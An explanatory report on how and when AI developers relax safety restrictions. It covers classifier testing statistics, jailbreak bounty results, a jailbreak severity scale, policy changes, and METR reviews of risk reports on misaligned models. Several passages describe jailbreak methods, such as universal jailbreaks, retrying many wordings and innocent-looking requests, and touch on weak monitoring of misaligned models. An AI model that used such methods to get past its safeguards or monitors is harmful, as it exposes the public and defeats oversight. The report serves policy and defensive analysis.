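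Government expectations can also keep restrictions in place. When the export controls on Fable 5 ended, Anthropic promised to give officials early access to its models and safeguards, and to share the new safeguards it builds after a serious jailbreak so that the government can test them. It also promised dedicated teams and computing power for joint research. Officials who have tested and approved a safeguard will want an explanation if the company later weakens it, even if the original reason for it is gone.

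Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the company to keep its ASL-3 protections against biological and chemical weapons, or replace them with "equally or more robust measures over time". Because this requirement concerns how hard the protections are to defeat, Anthropic can let its models answer more harmless biology questions without breaking it, as long as people seeking a weapon find it no easier to get help.

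### Revenue and competition

Blocked customers complain and may leave, so a company faces daily pressure to relax its safeguards. Changes to Anthropic's policy show how strong such pressures can be. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, says that Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The new version sets out the measures the company plans to take whatever its rivals do, and separately recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone.

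Anthropic's reason was that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". This is a real problem, because a careful company that drops out of the race loses influence over it. But every rival can make the same argument, and if they all act on it, the least careful company sets everyone's standard.

Smaller changes also made the policy less demanding. In its version history, Anthropic (2026) reports that in 2024 it finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, reasoning that rushed tests were worse. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders. Each change had a sensible explanation, and Anthropic has tightened some rules too. In April 2026 it gave its Long-Term Benefit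 Trust, a body that oversees the company, the power to approve outside reviewers. Still, a company notices much more easily that a rule is impractical when the rule slows its own work.

Developers sometimes resist these pressures. OpenAI said on 7 August 2026 that it had paused parts of developing its Astra model after tests showed significant progress in hacking, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after models misbehaved in a series of incidents.

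Companies are probably more likely to relax a limit too early if it annoys many paying customers, such as programmers, and to keep it too long if it affects a small group, such as virologists, whose complaints have little effect on revenue. Anthropic's record fits this pattern, since it unblocked searches for software flaws within twelve weeks and still blocks professional virology. But Anthropic would also have done this if it had judged virology more dangerous, so its record can't show which explanation is right.

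### Replaying old traffic

To gather evidence for relaxing a restriction, a developer can start by running a month of requests from its own logs through both the current classifier and a narrower candidate, then comparing the decisions. The test doesn't change the answers users get, so it is safe to run even for dangerous subjects.

When comparing a candidate classifier with the current one, the developer only needs to review the requests on which they disagree. Suppose the current classifier blocked 50,000 requests and the candidate would block only 20,000 of them. Experts would then read a random 3,000 of the 30,000 requests that would newly get an answer. The developer can also have the stronger model answer each sampled request and check whether the answer would have helped an attacker.

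If a share m of the requests is harmful, the chance that the experts find no harmful requests in a random sample of n is (1 − m)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when m is about 3/n. So if they find none in 3,000, the developer can be 95% confident that the share is below 0.1%, or at most about 30 of the 30,000. A single harmful request in the sample would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

The same rule applies when testers send harmful requests to a classifier and count the ones it misses. If it misses none of n requests, they can be 95% confident that its miss rate is below about 3/n.

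| Harmful test requests, none missed | Highest plausible miss rate |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

These limits help readers interpret claims such as "caught every harmful request". The highest miss rate compatible with a perfect score is ten times as high for a test of 300 requests as for a test of 3,000. A developer that announces a perfect score should therefore also publish the number of requests.

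Replaying logged requests gives good evidence of how many harmless requests a change will release, but much weaker evidence of how many harmful ones will follow, because the old rule affected what people asked. Attackers who knew that Fable 5 would block them had little reason to try, and some will start when they hear that the rule has changed. The logs also leave out customers who don't let the developer store their data.

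### Attackers who choose their requests

The 3/n rule assumes that test requests and future requests are drawn at random from the same pool, but an attacker does not choose requests at random. If a classifier misses 0.1% of harmful requests and an attacker can try 3,000 different wordings, the chance that at least one gets through is 95%. A classifier could therefore pass a test of 3,000 requests without a miss and still let an attacker through within 3,000 tries.

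Imperfect safeguards protect better against long projects. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) estimates that a non-expert would need dozens of answers to make a weapon. At a miss rate of 0.1%, an attacker who had to find a new wording for each question would need about 30,000 attempts to get 30 answers, and monitoring should catch that. A universal jailbreak removes this protection because the same trick works for all 30 questions.

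Attackers can also use requests that no tester would include in a set of harmful requests, such as the innocent-looking ones Trajectory Labs used on Fable 5.1. A classifier could block all of 30,000 openly harmful requests and still allow every one of the innocent-looking ones.

Developers therefore pay people to attack their safeguards and measure how long it takes them to succeed. In 2025 Anthropic ran a public challenge in which testers had to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four got answers to all eight. They needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. People who had got answers to seven questions needed three more hours for the last one.

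The testers also had help that a criminal would lack. A grader told them whether each answer was good enough, and the sixth question took at least 40 rounds of this feedback. An attacker without a grader might not recognise a wrong answer until an experiment failed.

The jailbreaks usually made the answers worse. Anthropic counted the important details in each answer, and the jailbroken answers averaged about 69% as many as answers from a model without safeguards. But on one of the eight questions, the jailbroken answers scored slightly higher. Anthropic also notes that testers moved on as soon as they had passed a question, so a patient attacker could probably have recovered some of the missing detail.

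These results came from an earlier system with larger classifiers and a higher false-positive target than the one Anthropic deployed, and Anthropic warned that the deployed system might be easier to break. The same warning applies whenever a developer relaxes a classifier. If the strict version withstood the attacks in a bounty, that does not show that the looser one would, so the developer has to repeat the attacks on the version it plans to release.

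That used to take months, but automation may make it routine. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic aimed to build an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all its bounty participants combined. In October 2026 it announced that it had met this goal, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it ran on its biological weapons classifiers from April to September. If the comparison is sound, Anthropic can now attack the old and new versions of a classifier equally hard before every relaxation. Human testers will still be useful, since an automated attacker may miss the same attacks that its builders would miss.

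### Limited trials, and harms too rare to count

For routine security work, a developer can test the looser limit on a small random share of accounts, with a written rule for when to restore the old limit. Restoring the old classifier is quick, and Anthropic estimates that even adjusting a classifier to fix a new weakness often takes one to ten days.

Small trials can miss misuse. If one account in 100,000 would abuse the new permission, a trial with 100,000 accounts has a 37% chance of including no such account. An attacker who hears about the trial can also open more accounts to improve their chance of getting in. If the trial includes 1% of accounts, someone who controls 100 of them has a 63% chance of getting at least one in. The developer can reduce this risk by choosing only accounts that existed before it announced the trial.

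Counting incidents is nearly useless for estimating the risk of a catastrophe. Twelve months without one only rules out, with 95% confidence, a monthly chance above about 22%. Showing that the chance was below one in 1,000 per year would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe, under unchanged conditions. Anthropic's ASL-3 report treats the risk that AI helps someone build a weapon as serious, but says that nobody can yet estimate it from real-world statistics.

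A developer that wants to relax its biology limits has to rely on indirect evidence, such as uplift tests and checks on whether the newly permitted answers would help with any of the hard steps in causing a pandemic. Neither gives the probability of a pandemic, but both can show that a particular block does little to prevent one.

### What other models already offer

Anthropic has built comparison with other models into its draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it published in July 2026 after the dispute over Amazon's report. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors add up scores for four properties of a jailbreak:

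| Property | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets help that existing tools don't give, even to experts |
| Breadth | The same technique works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Turning the technique into a working attack takes little skill or effort |
| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find |

If a jailbreak's capability gain is zero, the assessment stops there and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however easy or well known it is. Amazon's technique would probably have been CJS-0, because weaker models could do the same.

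Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software. Before the flaw became public in December 2021, a jailbreak that made a model discover it would have rated highly because no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would rate zero today because every scanner now detects Log4Shell.

Anthropic designed the scale to judge jailbreaks, but a developer could also use it to review its own blocks. For each kind of request it blocks, the developer would rate how serious a jailbreak would be if it unlocked only that kind. If the rating is CJS-0, the block prevents no harm directly, and the developer should remove it unless it is needed as a buffer.

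The draft lets assessors rate a jailbreak above its calculated level, for instance when it reveals a single devastating flaw in common software, but never below it. This makes sense during an emergency, when an underestimate is the worse mistake. To decide which blocks to lift, assessors would also need to be able to lower a level that is too high.

Anthropic measures biology risk differently, against a fixed baseline. Its ASL-3 report defines harm as what AI adds to the tools attackers had in 2023, and its current policy uses 2023 models as the comparison for novel weapons. Improvements in rival models therefore can't lower the measured risk. That may help explain why Anthropic tied some of its cybersecurity limits, but not its biology limits, to what other models can do.

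Both baselines can mislead. If the baseline moves, each company can cite the previous company's release as a reason to relax, and small steps can add up, as they did with GPT-2. If the baseline is fixed, a developer can keep blocking answers that anyone can download. The moving baseline seems right for deciding whether a particular block still prevents anything, and the fixed one for judging how dangerous the industry as a whole has become. Anthropic's policy allows for the second judgement, because the company promises to say when its models pose significant risks, even if it adds little to what rivals have already done.

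### Rules for deciding when to relax

Someone still has to act on the evidence, and a rule written in advance can make that easier. The simplest such rule is a sunset clause, which ends a restriction on a set date unless somebody renews it. Sunset clauses don't always work. Congress set 16 surveillance provisions of the 2001 Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005, then made 14 permanent. A sunset clause would also be reckless for a limit on pathogen design, because the limit could end without any evidence that lifting it was safe.

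A milder version would require a named executive to renew each restriction every few months and publish the reasons. This would address Weaver's problem, because someone would then be publicly responsible for keeping a needless restriction, as well as for lifting one.

A published threshold ties the decision to lift a restriction to a result instead of a date. A developer could announce that it will unblock a class of hacking tasks once two free models each complete at least 90% as many of them as its own model does. Weaver noted that politicians sometimes protect themselves from blame by limiting their own choices in advance, and Meta benefited from this when it tied the end of its Covid-19 rule to the WHO's declaration. An executive who relaxes a limit because a published condition has been met is much safer from blame than one who relied on private judgement.

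Thresholds can also be badly chosen, and developers can tune a system to pass a known test. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance and began to make an overall case for each model. Tests specified in advance could miss new dangers or be too cautious. The change made Anthropic's decisions more flexible but harder for outsiders to predict or check. A developer could publish the threshold but keep the test questions secret, which would preserve some flexibility and still let outsiders predict or check its decisions to some extent.

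Another option is to shift the burden of proof over time. At launch, anyone who wants to relax a restriction has to show that doing so is safe, but after an agreed period, anyone who wants to keep it has to show that it is still needed. Suppose in the worked example that three months of testing have left the chance of danger at 5%, and no better evidence is coming. Lifting the restriction has an expected harm of 25, while keeping it for the other 33 months has an expected loss of about 31, so the developer should lift it. If the harm were 5,000 instead of 500, lifting the restriction would have an expected harm of 250, and the developer should keep it. Shifting the burden is therefore reasonable for most software security work but not for capabilities that could start a pandemic.

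### What the developers' frameworks allow

Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current in December, has no procedure for lowering a safeguard, but it does restrict changes. The company must try hard to make sure that lasting changes don't significantly increase the risk. It must also describe its protections in a Risk Report, a public assessment that it issues every three to six months, and then either keep to that description or record noteworthy changes, usually in the next report. The public might therefore learn how a relaxation affected Anthropic's assessment only months later.

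The policy sets thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, misaligned models and automated research, but none for hacking. It therefore gives no rule for lifting the limits that most of Fable's blocked users ran into.

No clause lets Anthropic weaken a safeguard just because a competitor has released a riskier model. Its commitments about competitors mostly require more caution. For example, if all its relevant rivals have strong protections, it must match them or delay. But a rival's progress can end one commitment. If Anthropic is clearly ahead with a model that can automate AI research, it must delay until it has a strong argument that the danger is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead.

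Anthropic can also argue that its model adds little to a danger others have already created. If that argument is a major factor in a decision to go ahead while the industry's overall risk is high, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve. This check is useful because comparison with rivals is the easiest argument for a company under commercial pressure to make.

In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it might lower its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall danger. It would also keep its own safeguards stricter than the other developer's. Google DeepMind wrote in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption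 of the protections might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, but it did not list conditions like OpenAI's.

OpenAI's clause is the better example of how to relax a safeguard, because the company has to announce the change and give a reason that others can dispute. Its weakness is that OpenAI decides whether the conditions are met.

### Can a developer's own case be trusted?

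The best evidence on this comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models and reviews developers' claims about risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which pursue goals their developer did not intend, was low. In October, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

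They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Anyone who read only the public version would have formed too favourable a view of the safeguards, even though the report's conclusion was probably correct.

An argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited does not carry over to the next model. A developer may conclude from a year without incidents that its safeguards work, when the model may simply have been too weak to do much harm. The developer could then loosen those safeguards just as its models become dangerous.

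The October review was fairly light. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication or remove any passage. It removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. METR's other reviews found similar gaps between conclusions and arguments. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR did not think that Anthropic's February report adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low. In its review of the August report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

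Giving reviewers more access doesn't always give the public more evidence to check. Anthropic shared extensive private data with METR for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It then removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. Readers could see METR's conclusions but had to trust its judgement of the missing evidence.

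Cotra thinks people are discussing audits of such claims before the science can support them, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could prove wrong. This is a strong objection to relying on audits of misalignment, but it applies less to classifiers, because an outsider can test whether a new version misses more harmful requests than the old one.

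Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review only when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model that can automate AI research, or when the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. Loosening the limits on biology or hacking does not trigger a review. Anthropic already gives government testers its new safeguards, so it could also have them compare the old and new classifiers before each relaxation and publish how often each one misses harmful requests.
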